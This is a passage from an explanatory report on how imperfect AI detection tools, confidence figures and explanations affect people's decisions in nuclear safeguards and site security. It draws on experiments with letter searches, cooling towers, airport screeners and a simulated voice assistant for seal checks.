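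The evidence is weaker for the other part of the central finding, that people catch a smaller share of errors as the tool improves. Masters rejected significantly fewer false positives with the 95% tool than with the 50% tool, but each of them saw only two false positives from the better tool. Among general workers, the declines in the table are not statistically significant. When two-thirds of the errors were misses, general workers found 46% of the missed targets with the 70% tool and only 26% with the 90% tool, a significant fall. When two-thirds were false positives, however, the share of false positives they rejected rose from 58% with the 70% tool to 89% with the 90% tool. The instruction experiments showed no consistent trend. It is reasonable to expect some complacency with a very good tool, but these data are not enough to estimate how much.

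The choice of participants affected the results more than the tool's accuracy did. With the same images, the same 80% accurate tool and almost the same instructions, masters rejected 97% of false positives, while general workers rejected 33%. Some general workers rejected nearly every false positive and others accepted nearly every one. Trained security staff may behave more like the masters, but none took part, and neither group had anything to lose from a mistake.

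### When the gain outweighs the loss

General workers using a tool that was 90% accurate, and whose only errors were missed targets, judged 92% of images correctly, compared with 80% for people working alone. That is about 10 mistakes in 120 images instead of 24. But of the 12 targets the tool failed to mark, people using it missed 7.6 on average, whereas they would have missed 3.1 at the unaided rate. The tool therefore prevented about 19 mistakes on the other 108 images and added between four and five on these 12.

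If all missed targets are equally serious, this tool is clearly worth having. It can do net harm only if the targets it fails to mark are much more serious than the ones it marks. This is a real possibility in nuclear security, because tools learn from examples and there are fewest examples of the most serious threats.

Suppose there are 1,000 targets, and the tool marks all 990 ordinary ones but none of the 10 serious ones. These numbers are invented, but the detection rates come from the experiments, including the rate of about 98% when the tool was right.

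| | Missed without the tool | Missed with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 990 ordinary targets | 257 | 20 |
| 10 grave targets | 2.6 | 6.3 |

The tool prevents about 237 ordinary misses but adds 3.7 grave ones, so it is worth having unless one grave miss is worse than about 64 ordinary ones. If an ordinary miss is a door left open and a grave one is a theft of enriched uranium, most sites would say the grave miss is worse than 64 ordinary ones. A site could still use the tool to check doors if somebody looked for thefts separately.

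The researchers deliberately spread the simulated tool's errors evenly over easy and hard images, but a real detector is more likely to fail on dark or cluttered images, which are also hard for people. People's unaided rate on those images would be below 74%, so the tool might reduce their performance by less, but the person and tool together would miss more of the targets.

### Why misses are harder to catch

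Participants had to look at one letter to check a box, but ten to check an image without a box. A person who finds a T can stop, but one who hasn't found it doesn't know whether to keep looking. In the baseline experiment, people answered faster when they found the T than when they missed it or there wasn't one.

Response times suggest that people fail to catch the AI's false positives and misses for different reasons. People who accepted a false positive answered faster than those who rejected it, so they probably hadn't checked the letter in the box. When the AI missed a target, people who also missed it took about as long as those who found it, so they seem to have searched, but not well enough. Closer attention should therefore be enough to catch most false positives, but catching misses also requires a successful search.

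People who overestimated the tool's accuracy also did worse when it was wrong. At the end of the accuracy experiment, participants estimated how often the tool had been right. Among those whose tool was right 50% of the time, people who overestimated it answered correctly 67% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 85% for those who estimated correctly. They all did equally well when it was right. Overtrust may have made people search less, or people who noticed fewer errors may have concluded that there were few. Most participants did not overestimate the tool. Across all accuracies, 42 people overestimated it and 98 underestimated it.

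An inspector reviewing footage has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Checking whether a marked minute shows a cask being moved takes about a minute, but confirming that nothing happened in a month of unmarked footage takes as long as reviewing it without the tool. Inspectors who use a tool like Euratom's don't look closely at the unmarked events at all. The rates at which participants found missed targets would then be too optimistic for inspectors, since participants were shown every image.

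### Do warnings help?

The easiest remedy is to tell people that the tool makes mistakes. In the last two experiments, Matzen and colleagues ended the instructions with one of six messages. The figures below are averages across the tool's three accuracy levels.

| Final instruction | Missed targets found | False positives rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Classify all images correctly | 26% | 43% |
| Images with a target matter most | 31% | 49% |
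| Images without a target matter most | 42% | 57% |
| Watch for the tool's errors in general | 37% | 59% |
| Watch for targets the tool has missed | 31% | 43% |
| Watch for the tool's false positives | 29% | 47% |

Specific warnings helped little. People told to look out for missed targets found 31% of those the AI had missed, which was not significantly different from the result with the plain instruction. A general warning about errors worked better, significantly improving how people handled both misses and false positives.

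The message that most helped people find missed targets was that correctly identifying the images without a target was the most important part of the task. It didn't ask people to look for missed targets, but Matzen and colleagues think they took it as a reason to spend longer on the images without boxes, and so found targets the tool had missed. This explanation fits the response times, but the researchers had also considered that people might instead concentrate on checking the boxes, as other groups of users might well do.

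For an inspector, the equivalent would be an instruction to confirm, as a separate task, that the unmarked footage is clear. This would be worth trying, but the improvement in the experiment was limited. Even with the best instruction, people found 42% of the missed targets, compared with 74% without a tool. Matzen and colleagues compare their result with a study of cancer screening by Kunar and Watson, in which a warning about relying on the computer's marks also had little effect. Telling people not to use the marks at all helped when the marks were wrong, but it defeats the purpose of having the tool.

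### Novices, experts and cooling towers

Unlike a T, much of what inspectors look for takes knowledge to recognise, so Gastelum and colleagues repeated the test with photographs of real structures. Participants judged whether each one showed a hyperboloid cooling tower, the broad kind with a narrow waist that many power stations have. The other photographs showed windmills, smokestacks and steam plumes whose source was out of view. The simulated tool was right 80% of the time. The novices were online workers, and the experts were a small number of nuclear fuel cycle specialists from Sandia.

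Novices gained the most from correct boxes, but both false positives and misses made them less accurate than they were with no tool. False positives did more damage here than in the letter task. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2021) reports that false positives reduced accuracy on letters only when the tool was at its most accurate, but reduced accuracy on cooling towers with the 80% tool. *User Performance Differences in Domain-General and Domain-Specific Interactions with ML* (Gastelum, Divis and colleagues, 2021) reports that overall accuracy on photographs without a cooling tower was lower with the tool than without it. These results are a good reason not to apply the advice about imperfect tools to people who are new to a task.

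The likely cause is that novices couldn't tell whether the boxes were correct. Users can easily reject a false positive only if they know what the target looks like, and someone unsure whether a squat chimney counts as a cooling tower may defer to the software. In *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues found that novices relied on the tool more than experts did for the hardest images.

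Experts also did better when the tool was right, and when it was wrong they did no worse than without it. This is encouraging because inspectors and alarm-station operators are experts at their own jobs. But Gastelum and colleagues describe the comparison as a small case study, with too few specialists to rule out a moderate drop in performance. Participants in the letter task also knew exactly what they were looking for, yet they found fewer targets when the tool had missed them. Expertise probably protects people better against false positives than against misses.

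Expertise also doesn't extend to every part of a job. Gastelum and colleagues expect inspectors to make decisions more like novices when they face unfamiliar equipment, and recommend different tools for users with different levels of experience. A guard who has searched thousands of lunch bags could also decide more like a novice when judging an X-ray image of a specialist contractor's instruments.

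Other tasks show a similar pattern. ICREA (2025), a Catalan research institution, describes an experiment on matching faces, a task similar to what access-control staff do. Good AI advice improved people's performance, but advice that reversed the AI's real output reduced it by a larger amount, especially on difficult faces. Advice that is always reversed is an extreme test, so the size of the harm is a poor guide to the effect of ordinary errors. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions* (2023) likewise concludes that accurate software suggestions can help people decide how sensitive a document is, but inaccurate ones may impair those decisions.

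Experts can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. *Algorithm Augmented Work*, a study of workers using an algorithmic tool, found that the most experienced workers were best able to complement the tool but rejected its advice because they felt more accountable for the consequences of accepting it. Security staff may have to explain their decisions to an inquiry, so they have a similar reason to be wary. Experience may therefore protect a site from a tool's errors but also reduce the tool's benefit. The balance probably depends on the job. *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks* (Divis, Howell and colleagues, 2022) found enough difference between a safeguards task and a general one to recommend testing each tool in the setting where people will use it.

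### Airport screeners and the misplaced mark

The best evidence from working security staff comes from airports. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested 112 professional cabin-baggage screeners at an international airport and analysed the results of 99. The screeners had up to 15 seconds to look for bombs, guns and knives in each of 534 realistic X-ray images. A simulated explosives detector drew a red frame around anything it classified as a bomb. It marked 48 of the 64 bombs and drew 32 frames where there was no bomb.

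The researchers varied where those 32 wrong frames appeared. One group saw them only on harmless bags, another saw them only on bags with a gun or a knife outside the frame, and a third saw an equal mixture. Screeners had to click on the object they considered dangerous, so unlike people in the letter task, they couldn't get the right answer by accident.

Knife detection was about 8 percentage points lower among screeners who saw misplaced frames than among those whose wrong frames were all on harmless bags. In the group where every wrong frame was misplaced, only half of the knife images had one, so if the whole loss came from those images, the frame reduced detection on them by about 16 points. The loss was smaller for guns, which are easier to see. Huegli and colleagues suggest that a frame may cause people to stop searching for other items. The detector was designed to find explosives,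 not knives, but its mistakes impaired the screeners' own search for knives.

The same screeners were good at finding bombs the detector had missed. They found between 90% and 93% of all bombs, although the detector marked only 75%. Even if they accepted every correct frame, they must have found at least 60% of the unmarked bombs, which is better than general workers did with unmarked Ts. The screeners were trained and certified for this work, and before the test they had practised on 66 images, with feedback after each. Only 60% of the detector's frames were correct, which Huegli and colleagues consider too few for anyone to become complacent. Screeners might therefore be less careful with a better detector, though the study didn't test one.

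All three groups of screeners rated their trust at about 3 on a 7-point scale, even though one group detected more knives than the others. A site that relied on a trust questionnaire would have missed this difference.

These results should carry over quite well to searches at a nuclear site's gate, where staff do similar work with similar machines. But 24% of the test images contained a prohibited item, compared with 2% to 4% at airports, even counting the fake threats that managers insert. Huegli and colleagues expect misplaced frames to do more harm when real threats are rarer.

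They propose that the first screener no longer be asked whether a frame is correct. Every framed bag would go to a second search, by hand or with a test for traces of explosives, and the screener would still examine every image for other items. With a false-positive rate of 7%, a gate that handles 500 bags a day (an invented number) would send about 35 harmless ones to a second search. A power plant could probably manage this more easily than an airport, where queuing passengers have flights to catch.

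### Should the tool report more to miss less?

People handle false positives better than misses, so Gastelum and colleagues advise developers to lower the threshold at which a tool marks something, which produces more false positives but fewer misses. They expect safeguards procedures to handle the extra work, because an analyst who is unsure about a mark can ask a colleague.

The error-mix experiment offers some further support. When false positives made up two-thirds of the 90% tool's errors, people rejected 89% of the false positives, compared with 50% when they made up one-third. People also found more of the targets the tool missed when false positives were the larger share (44% compared with 26%), but this difference was not statistically significant. One possible explanation is that obvious errors remind users to check.

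How much extra work a lower threshold creates depends on the base rate and on how long each check takes. Suppose a tool with a sensitivity (d′) of 2.5 examines 10,000 images, 10 of which contain a real target. A threshold that marks 80% of targets leaves two unmarked and produces about 490 false positives. Lowering the threshold until the tool marks 95% leaves an average of half a target unmarked but produces about 1,960 false positives. If users find 98% of marked targets and 37% of unmarked ones, as in the earlier example, they find an average of 0.9 more targets at the lower threshold, with about 1,470 more false positives.

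An inspector who needs five seconds to dismiss a false positive would spend two more hours, which is reasonable for one more detection. An alarm-station operator who needs 45 seconds for each would spend more than 18 hours and might respond late to a real alarm. If there were only one target in the 10,000 images, each extra detection would take about ten times as long.

This calculation probably makes the lower threshold look better than it is, because it assumes that users keep checking carefully. With the lower threshold, only about one mark in 200 would be correct. In the Sandia experiments, even the worst tool's marks were correct more than 40% of the time, so the finding that people handle false positives well comes from conditions where marks were usually worth checking. Matzen and colleagues cite work by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley in which participants did a tracking task while an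 automated aid monitored a system. Participants performed worse when the aid was prone to false alarms than when it was prone to misses, because they had to evaluate every alert. An alarm-station operator with other duties is more like those participants than like someone looking at one image at a time.

Sandia's advice therefore suits the review of recorded footage, where experts can dismiss a mark in seconds and nobody is waiting. At a perimeter, each false positive takes longer and delays the response to other alarms, so a lower threshold is justified only if the site has measured how many extra alarms its operators can assess properly. Novices need a tool that produces fewer misses and fewer false positives, which moving the threshold cannot achieve.

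## Does telling inspectors how sure the AI is, or what it saw, improve their decisions?

A box around a letter shows the user the tool's answer but doesn't help them decide whether to accept it. Designers can add confidence information, which is an estimate of how likely the output is to be correct, or an explanation, such as where on a seal the software found a scratch. Sandia has tested both with a simulated assistant for safeguards inspectors. Confidence information helped people reject wrong answers, and the explanation slightly raised their trust. Both made people more likely to overlook a different kind of error.

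### An assistant that speaks

Safeguards inspectors seal containers of nuclear material so they can tell at the next visit whether anyone has opened them. They often check the seals in loud industrial halls, wearing protective equipment, jet-lagged and working in a second language. A voice assistant would let them keep their eyes on the seal. But Gastelum, Divis and colleagues point out in *Building Trust in Safeguards Voice User Interfaces* that earlier research on inspectors' trust dealt with visual tools, and that speech raises new questions.

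The team's simulated assistant is called VAL (Voice Assistant Laboratory). *Is this nuclear material secure?* (Divis, Coram and colleagues, 2024) describes a first study of seal checking with VAL. Later experiments on confidence and explanations built on that study, and *Trust Factors in Voice User Interfaces for International Nuclear Safeguards Inspectors* (Coram, Divis and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of two of them.

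In both experiments, participants looked at a seal, heard a sentence such as "Seal 35489 shows signs of tamper," and decided whether to keep the seal or to remove and replace it. Some scratches counted as tampering and others as normal wear, and the researchers had separately measured how hard each was to judge. On some trials VAL gave the wrong seal number, with digits transposed, and the right decision was to remove the seal even if it showed only wear.

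Each person judged 75 seals:

| VAL's report | True state of the seal | Trials | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Tampering | 20 | Remove |
| Tampering | Normal wear | 10 | Keep |
| Normal wear | Tampering | 5 | Remove |
| Normal wear, right number | Normal wear | 32 | Keep |
| Normal wear, wrong number | Normal wear | 8 | Remove |

VAL was right about tampering on 60 of the 75 trials, or 80%. If a wrong seal number also counts as an error, it was right on 52, or 69%. Its reports of tampering were less reliable (20 of 30 correct) than its reports of normal wear (40 of 45).

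The location experiment had 237 participants. Some heard only that a seal showed tampering, some also heard the side ("on the front"), and some heard the exact area ("on the front lower left"). The confidence experiment had 158 participants, who heard either no confidence information, a phrase such as "medium confidence", a percentage in steps of five (65%), or a percentage to one decimal place (64.9%). In both experiments, VAL gave the extra information only when it reported tampering, which it did on 30 of the 75 trials.

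The participants were members of the US public, not inspectors. They were recruited through the online service Prolific and paid $6 plus three cents for each correct decision. The comparison groups also used VAL, so the experiments measured the value of the added information rather than the value of having an assistant.

### What confidence and location each changed

Apart from the trials with wrong numbers, VAL made 15 errors per session, and participants accepted about a third of them, or about five each.

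People who received confidence information accepted fewer of VAL's errors and dealt with false positives faster. A false report of tampering normally slowed people down because they kept looking for a scratch that wasn't there. *Trust in a Safeguards Voice User Interface* (Gastelum, Divis and colleagues, 2024) adds that a low confidence level reduced this delay, apparently by helping people decide to stop looking, and made them more accurate when VAL was wrong.

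Confidence information could not directly help with the five seals where VAL missed the tampering, because in those cases VAL reported normal wear and gave no confidence level. Misses are also the errors that people catch least often, as the letter experiments showed. An inspector might gain more from hearing "normal wear, low confidence" than from any confidence level attached to a report of tampering, but the VAL experiment did not include such a message.

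Participants who received location information rated VAL as slightly more trustworthy and reliable, but Coram and colleagues report no fall in how often they accepted its errors. When these participants did accept an error, they took longer to do so than the comparison group. They may have looked at the area VAL named, found a mark there and taken it for tampering. Members of the public wouldn't know how a tampering scratch differs from wear, and a location such as "front lower left" doesn't explain the difference. Trained inspectors might make better use of the same information.

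Coram and colleagues recommend location information to calibrate trust, because participants underestimated VAL's reliability. This information did move the average rating in the right direction. But calibration also requires people to trust right outputs more than wrong ones, and there is no sign that naming a location helped with that. If participants had overestimated VAL's reliability, the same information might well have made their trust less accurate.

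Confidence information improved decisions about VAL's errors, but Gastelum and colleagues found no significant difference in ratings of trust or reliability. Similarly, the airport screeners' ratings did not reflect a difference in knife detection.

More detailed information made no significant difference in either experiment. If the groups were equal in size, about 80 people heard each version in the location experiment and 40 in the confidence experiment, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. Most participants preferred the exact location, and either words or round percentages for confidence, though they somewhat favored whichever version they had heard. A designer can reasonably follow these preferences. Sandia has also published an article on the same two factors, *The Impacts of Explainability and Confidence on User Trust*, in the *ESARDA Bulletin*, a European safeguards journal.

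### The wrong seal number

Participants often failed to notice a wrong seal number. Those who received location or confidence information failed more often than those who received neither.

VAL gave wrong numbers only when it reported normal wear, and those reports never included a location or a confidence level. Every group therefore heard the same kind of sentence on these eight trials, so message length cannot explain why some groups missed more wrong numbers. The extra detail on other trials probably led people to think the job was about tampering, so they paid less attention to the number throughout the session. Higher trust is a less convincing explanation, because confidence information made people miss more wrong numbers without raising their trust ratings.

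This harm may outweigh the benefit. Each session had ten false positives and eight wrong numbers, so if confidence information raised accuracy on false positives by ten percentage points and lowered it on wrong numbers by ten, a participant would gain one right decision and lose 0.8 on average. But in a real inspection, overlooking a wrong number is the more serious mistake. Accepting a false positive means replacing an intact seal, which uses up a seal and takes a few minutes. The number connects the seal to the inspectorate's records, so an inspector who overlooks a mismatch may sign off a seal that isn't the one on the list. The software may have misread the number, but the inspector has to notice the mismatch to find out.

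Coram and colleagues advise developers to protect secondary tasks when an interface strongly emphasises the main one. A voice assistant, for example, could read out the seal number, wait for the inspector to confirm it against the seal and the list, and only then report on tampering. A screen could show the number the software has read beside the number on record, highlight any digits that differ, and hold back the tampering result until the inspector has confirmed the match. The software could also compare the numbers itself, since this is tedious for people and easy for a computer. It would need a reliable reading, such as one from a barcode, because misreading the seal could also produce false mismatches.

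At an alarm station, an operator who sees "person, 92% confidence" in large type may pay less attention to secondary details such as the zone number beside it. Confusing zone 12 with zone 21 would send guards to the wrong part of the fence. The VAL experiments did not test this situation, but airport screeners had a similar problem when they missed knives after a frame appeared around something else. Designers who add a prominent confidence figure to an alarm should therefore test whether operators still read the zone correctly.

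### What "70%" has to mean

People can use a confidence figure only if it matches how often the tool is correct. A tool is calibrated if about 70% of the outputs it labels "70%" are correct, about 90% of those it labels "90%", and so on. Suppose an inspectorate checks the outcomes of 300 reports of tampering (the figures are invented).

| Stated confidence | Reports | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
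| 90% | 100 | 72 | 72% |
| 70% | 100 | 69 | 69% |
| 50% | 100 | 51 | 51% |

An inspector can trust the two lower figures. The highest is misleading because the tool states 90% when only 72% of those reports are correct. The developer could correct the figure to 72%, but the inspector would then see that the top two levels are practically the same.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, cites earlier work showing that modern neural networks are poorly calibrated and that their high-confidence predictions are often wrong. An image classifier's raw score may look like a probability without being one, so the developer has to compare it with known cases before anyone treats it as a probability.

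Confidence figures can be calibrated without helping people spot errors. Of VAL's 30 tampering reports, 20 were correct. If VAL had attached "67%" to every report, the figures would have been perfectly calibrated, but they would not have helped people distinguish the 20 correct reports from the 10 wrong ones. To be useful, the figures have to vary, with high ones mostly on correct outputs and low ones mostly on errors.

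They also have to suit the place where people use the tool. The chance that a report is correct depends on the base rate as well as on the software:

odds after the report = odds before × (share of tampered seals reported ÷ share of intact seals reported)

VAL reported tampering on 20 of the 25 tampered seals (80%) and 10 of the 50 others (20%), so a report multiplied the odds of tampering by four. In the experiment, this raised the odds from 1:2 to 2:1, a probability of 67%. If only one seal in 1,000 showed tampering, a report would raise the odds from 1:999 to 4:999, a probability of 0.4%. For the same scratch, the software should therefore display "67%" in the experiment and "0.4%" in the field if tampering is that rare there. If a developer calibrated the tool on a collection in which a third of the pictures showed tampering, then delivered it unchanged, inspectors in that field would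 see a figure more than 150 times too high.

Correcting for this requires an estimate of how often tampering happens, which nobody can measure well because confirmed cases are rare. A site can measure the two shares in the formula, one from staged tests and the other from ordinary harmless cases. Telling users something like "the tool marks 20 in every 100 intact seals" may therefore be more honest than giving a probability that rests on a guess.

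Checking calibration takes many cases. An inspectorate would need about 320 reports labelled "70%" to confirm, to within five percentage points, that such reports are right 70% of the time. It would need more than 870,000 reports to justify the decimal in "64.9%", which implies accuracy to a tenth of a point. The most finely graded version in the confidence experiment is therefore more precise than any seal checker could justify, and participants did no better with it.

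Even a well-calibrated confidence figure improves a decision only if it could change what the person does. In the VAL task, every wrong decision cost the same three cents, so it made sense to remove a seal only if tampering was more likely than not. If leaving a tampered seal in place were instead 99 times as bad as replacing an intact one, an inspector should replace any seal with more than a 1% chance of tampering, whether the figure was 40% or 90%. An inspector who learned to dismiss low-confidence reports, as VAL's users did, would save a few seals at the risk of leaving a tampered one in place. The figure would be more useful for deciding which seals to examine first, or how long to examine them.

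An alarm station could use the AI's confidence figure in the same way. Operators have to assess every alarm, so they can't skip one because its figure is low. But when a squall sets off a hundred alarms together, sorting them by a reliable figure could put the real one near the front of the queue.

### How closely people follow the figure

In most experiments outside the nuclear field, people respond to the confidence an AI states, so a wrong figure is harmful. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with AI advice and rated their own confidence from 1 to 7. Their ratings averaged about 5.9 when the AI expressed high certainty and 5.6 when it expressed low certainty, a difference of about 0.25 points. Whether the advice was correct made a smaller difference, about 0.14 points. These shifts are small, but they suggest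 that an overconfident tool makes its users overconfident too.

Cau and Spano studied loan approvals and job candidate screening, and found that the AI's confidence was the strongest predictor in both tasks, in an analysis that also included the type of explanation and how much people enjoy thinking. CG3HCI's *New UMUAI Paper* (2025), a summary of related work from the same university, likewise concludes that confidence cues can guide reliance but need careful calibration. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, by contrast, confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer, and its effect depended heavily on the quality of the explanation. People may rely less on the AI's confidence when they have better information.

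How often a tool reports high confidence can also affect trust. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* describes simulated investigations in which security analysts used an AI tool to sort alerts. The frequency of high-confidence alerts and the wording of explanations could push analysts towards either overreliance or lasting scepticism. If a perimeter system raised a "high confidence" alert for nearly every deer, operators would soon learn to ignore the label.

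### Suggesting a second measurement

A tool can also express doubt by recommending that the user repeat the check. Howell, Divis and colleagues (2026) tested this with VAL in *Second Chances*, which reports two experiments.

The first used the seal task. When VAL's confidence was low, it either suggested or required another run, and a comparison group heard neither. People who received suggestions trusted VAL more and were more accurate on intact seals that VAL had correctly reported as intact. They were slower on false positives, whereas confidence levels had made people faster. This makes sense because people can use a low confidence level to dismiss a report, while a suggested rerun gives them a reason to look again. An inspector with time to spare might prefer the suggested rerun, but an alarm-station operator with a queue might not.

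The second experiment, on measuring nuclear material, gave participants less chance to check VAL's work. Gastelum and colleagues note that on most seal trials, participants could have ignored VAL and still done reasonably well, because they could see the seal. In the measurement task, VAL read out the container number and a value from a remote detector, and participants compared that value with a written list of what the state had declared. They heard the measurement but never saw it, so measuring again was the only direct way to check it.

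One group could never remeasure, a second always could, and a third heard VAL suggest remeasuring when the value was close to the edge of the acceptable range or far outside it. People responded faster and complied more often when VAL recommended remeasuring. Most reported similar trust, but those who noticed a difference favoured the version with suggestions.

Gastelum and colleagues observe that users prefer options to requirements, even when they behave the same way under both. The seal experiment tested volunteers in half-hour sessions, so it provides little evidence about which is safer. A requirement is meant for tired inspectors who would skip an optional check at the end of a long day, and the experiment included none. A site could reasonably require the recheck for the few results with serious consequences and leave it optional for the rest.

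The benefit of a second measurement depends on why the first one might be wrong. Suppose VAL examines the same seal twice and reports tampering both times. If its errors are independent, each report multiplies the odds of tampering by four, so at the experiment's base rate the chance of tampering is 67% after the first report and 89% after the second. If VAL was wrong because the lighting made ordinary wear look like tampering, it will probably be wrong again under the same light, and the second report adds almost nothing. A useful suggestion would therefore specify what to change, such as the angle of the lamp or the position of the detector.

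Rechecking is meant to catch the tool's false positives, but it can also bias inspections toward misses. If the inspector repeats every suspicious measurement and accepts the container when the second one looks normal, a problem has to show up in both measurements to be detected. Detection therefore falls, as it does when two perimeter sensors must agree. Procedures can avoid this by combining the two values or by sending any disagreement to a colleague.

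The team also varied two other kinds of information in the measurement task. The first was provenance, or the history behind a value. VAL mentioned a container's earlier measurement, or that it was easy or difficult to measure, which made no large difference to trust. The second was the number of digits, from "3 grams" to "3.094 grams". Those results were still pending in July 2024, but whatever they show, the number of digits should match the instrument's accuracy. If a detector is accurate to a tenth of a gram, the last two digits of 3.094 are meaningless, and an inspector could waste time on a difference of 0.05 grams.

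### Explanations that people can check

An explanation lets users check an answer if it points them to something that would look different if the answer were wrong. For example, if the AI reports that "a person enters the picture from the left four seconds before the alarm", an operator can replay those seconds and see whether a person is there. "The movement pattern is consistent with a deliberate approach" sounds more expert, but it could equally describe a deer's movement, so it gives the operator a reason to agree without pointing to anything they can check.

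Total accuracy can improve even if an explanation just makes people accept more of a tool's outputs, right or wrong. Suppose it raises acceptance of both by six percentage points. With VAL's 60 correct and 15 wrong reports on tampering, people would accept 3.6 more correct reports and 0.9 more wrong ones. They would make 2.7 more right decisions overall, although they had become worse at catching errors. A good explanation leads people to accept more correct outputs and fewer wrong ones, so researchers need to count the two separately.

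That is a reason to be cautious about two experiments on spacecraft faults. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) had 30 people diagnose simulated faults with an AI agent, once with explanations and once without. Each person worked with an agent of high, medium or low accuracy. People performed better and had higher trust, confidence and awareness of the situation with explanations. The agent's accuracy affected their performance but not their trust. With only ten people at each accuracy level, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in trust, but it offers no evidence that people adjusted their trust to the agent's accuracy.

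In their later experiment, *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (2026), participants received either a likelihood in words or a numerical likelihood with a detailed justification. They did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the detailed version helped most in those cases. Because the number and the justification always came together, the result doesn't show which of them helped. The task also differed from perimeter security in that there was always a fault to find, whereas almost every perimeter alarm is harmless.

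Analysts who sort cybersecurity alerts do work closer to an alarm-station operator's. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) tested four displays on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each person classified 16 alerts, four per display, as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives. One display showed only the AI's confidence, on a continuous scale. Another gave a rationale of two or three sentences. The third, a counterfactual display, stated what would have changed the AI's recommendation, for example that the alert would have had lower priority if its source were not on a list of known threats. The fourth showed confidence and let people open a rationale.

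| Display | Alerts classified correctly | Seconds per alert | Workload rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence with optional rationale | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

The written rationale was the fastest to use, but novices trusted it too much. The counterfactual took longer because people examined it, and one participant called it the clearest way to test whether the AI's logic matched their own. This fits the distinction between explanations that mainly persuade, such as a fluent paragraph, and explanations an analyst can check, such as a claim that an address is on a threat list.

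However, the study is too weak to justify choosing one display over another. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the guidelines preliminary because the sample was small. Every condition included an explanation, so the table cannot show that any of the displays helped. The "trust calibration" scores came from a trust questionnaire, on which a higher score means more trust, not trust that better matches the AI's reliability. The guidelines also recommend showing trainees written rationales first, although novices were the ones who over-trusted them. Given these results, it would be safer to show trainees the counterfactual first, even though it takes extra seconds.

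*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) provides stronger evidence that explanations can increase confidence without improving decisions. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Seeing the AI's answer made them more accurate but not more confident. Seeing the explanation raised their mean confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not improve their accuracy further. After seeing the AI's answer, participants were right about half the time, even though they knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They would have done far better by accepting every AI answer, and the explanations didn't lead them to rely on the AI more when it was right.

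Explanations work better when they cite specific evidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* found that explanations citing particular evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between the person's answer and the AI's by 12%. It also cites a finding by Vasconcelos and colleagues that explanations help more when they show where and why the AI might fail than when they describe its reasoning in general. For example, an AI checking a seal could report that glare covers the lower left corner, and one monitoring a perimeter could report that the video was too dark to use and the alarm is based on radar alone.

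Reviewers have questioned the assumption that explanations are good because they create trust. After individual experiments gave mixed results, Atf and Lewis (2025) analysed 90 studies to re-examine the belief that making AI more explainable automatically increases trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews how researchers measure reliance on AI in decision-making.

Operators under time pressure also need explanations that they can check quickly. The counterfactual display took 4.5 seconds longer per alert than the written rationale, which hardly matters at a site with 80 alarms a day. During a shower that sets off 100 alarms, it would add seven and a half minutes to the queue. Plants that follow the US camera method already give operators a recording of the moments around the alarm, which is quick to check. An AI tool could start that recording at the point where it began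 tracking the moving object and outline the object, leaving the operator to judge whether it is a person.

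## What must a non-specialist know about a tool, especially a language model, to use it well?

To decide how closely to check a tool's outputs, users have to know what the tool is good for, where it fails and how its developers tested it. An explanation of one output helps them judge only that output. An operator who knows why the software raised one alarm may still not know how well it works in fog, or whether anyone has tried it in fog.

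Suppose an analyst asks a language model whether a site-visit report is consistent with a nonproliferation agreement, in which a state promises to keep its nuclear material out of weapons. The agreement allows 12 cylinders of uranium in a store and requires 30 days' notice before any cylinder leaves. The visitors counted 11 in the store and found the twelfth in a workshop, where a manager said it had arrived the week before for repainting. The model answers that the report is consistent, because the visitors saw all 12 cylinders and the limit is 12.

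Those facts are right, and if the analyst asks for reasons, the model can correctly cite the count and the limit. The answer is still wrong, because nothing in the report shows that the state gave notice. A test result would help the analyst more than the explanation. If the model had found 48 of 50 wrong quantities planted in old reports but only 21 of 50 missing notices, the analyst would know to look for the dates without relying on the model.

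### What a guard, an analyst and a manager need

Guards have the least time, so they need a few facts that change what they do at the gate, not an explanation of how a neural network works. A guard using an explosives detector like the airport screeners' should know that it doesn't look for knives, that a bag still needs a full search when the software draws no frame on it, and what to do when the software is down.

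An analyst can check a language model's answer against its source. To judge when checking is worthwhile, the analyst needs to know which documents the model was given, what kinds of questions people have tested it on, and whether its references lead to real passages. Analysts also need to know what information they may enter. Sandia National Laboratories (2025) reports that in May 2024 it became the first facility in the US nuclear security enterprise to give employees a language model for sensitive unclassified questions; this permission doesn't extend to a classified site-visit report.

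The manager decides whether to use the tool and for which jobs, so they need the test evidence itself: whose reports the testers used, how many, who marked the answers, and how often each type of error occurred. The number of cases matters because a tool that finds 21 of 50 missing notices in a test could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from about 29% to 56%. The manager also needs to know when the supplier changes the model, because the old results may no longer apply.

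### Why language models are harder to judge than detectors

A detector either marks a spot or doesn't, so a tester who knows the truth can count its hits, misses and false positives. A language model can answer the question about the cylinders in a sentence or in two pages, and it may get the count right, get the date wrong and leave out the notice. Longer answers have more room for error. If each claim independently had a 95% chance of being right, an answer with ten claims would be entirely right about 60% of the time.

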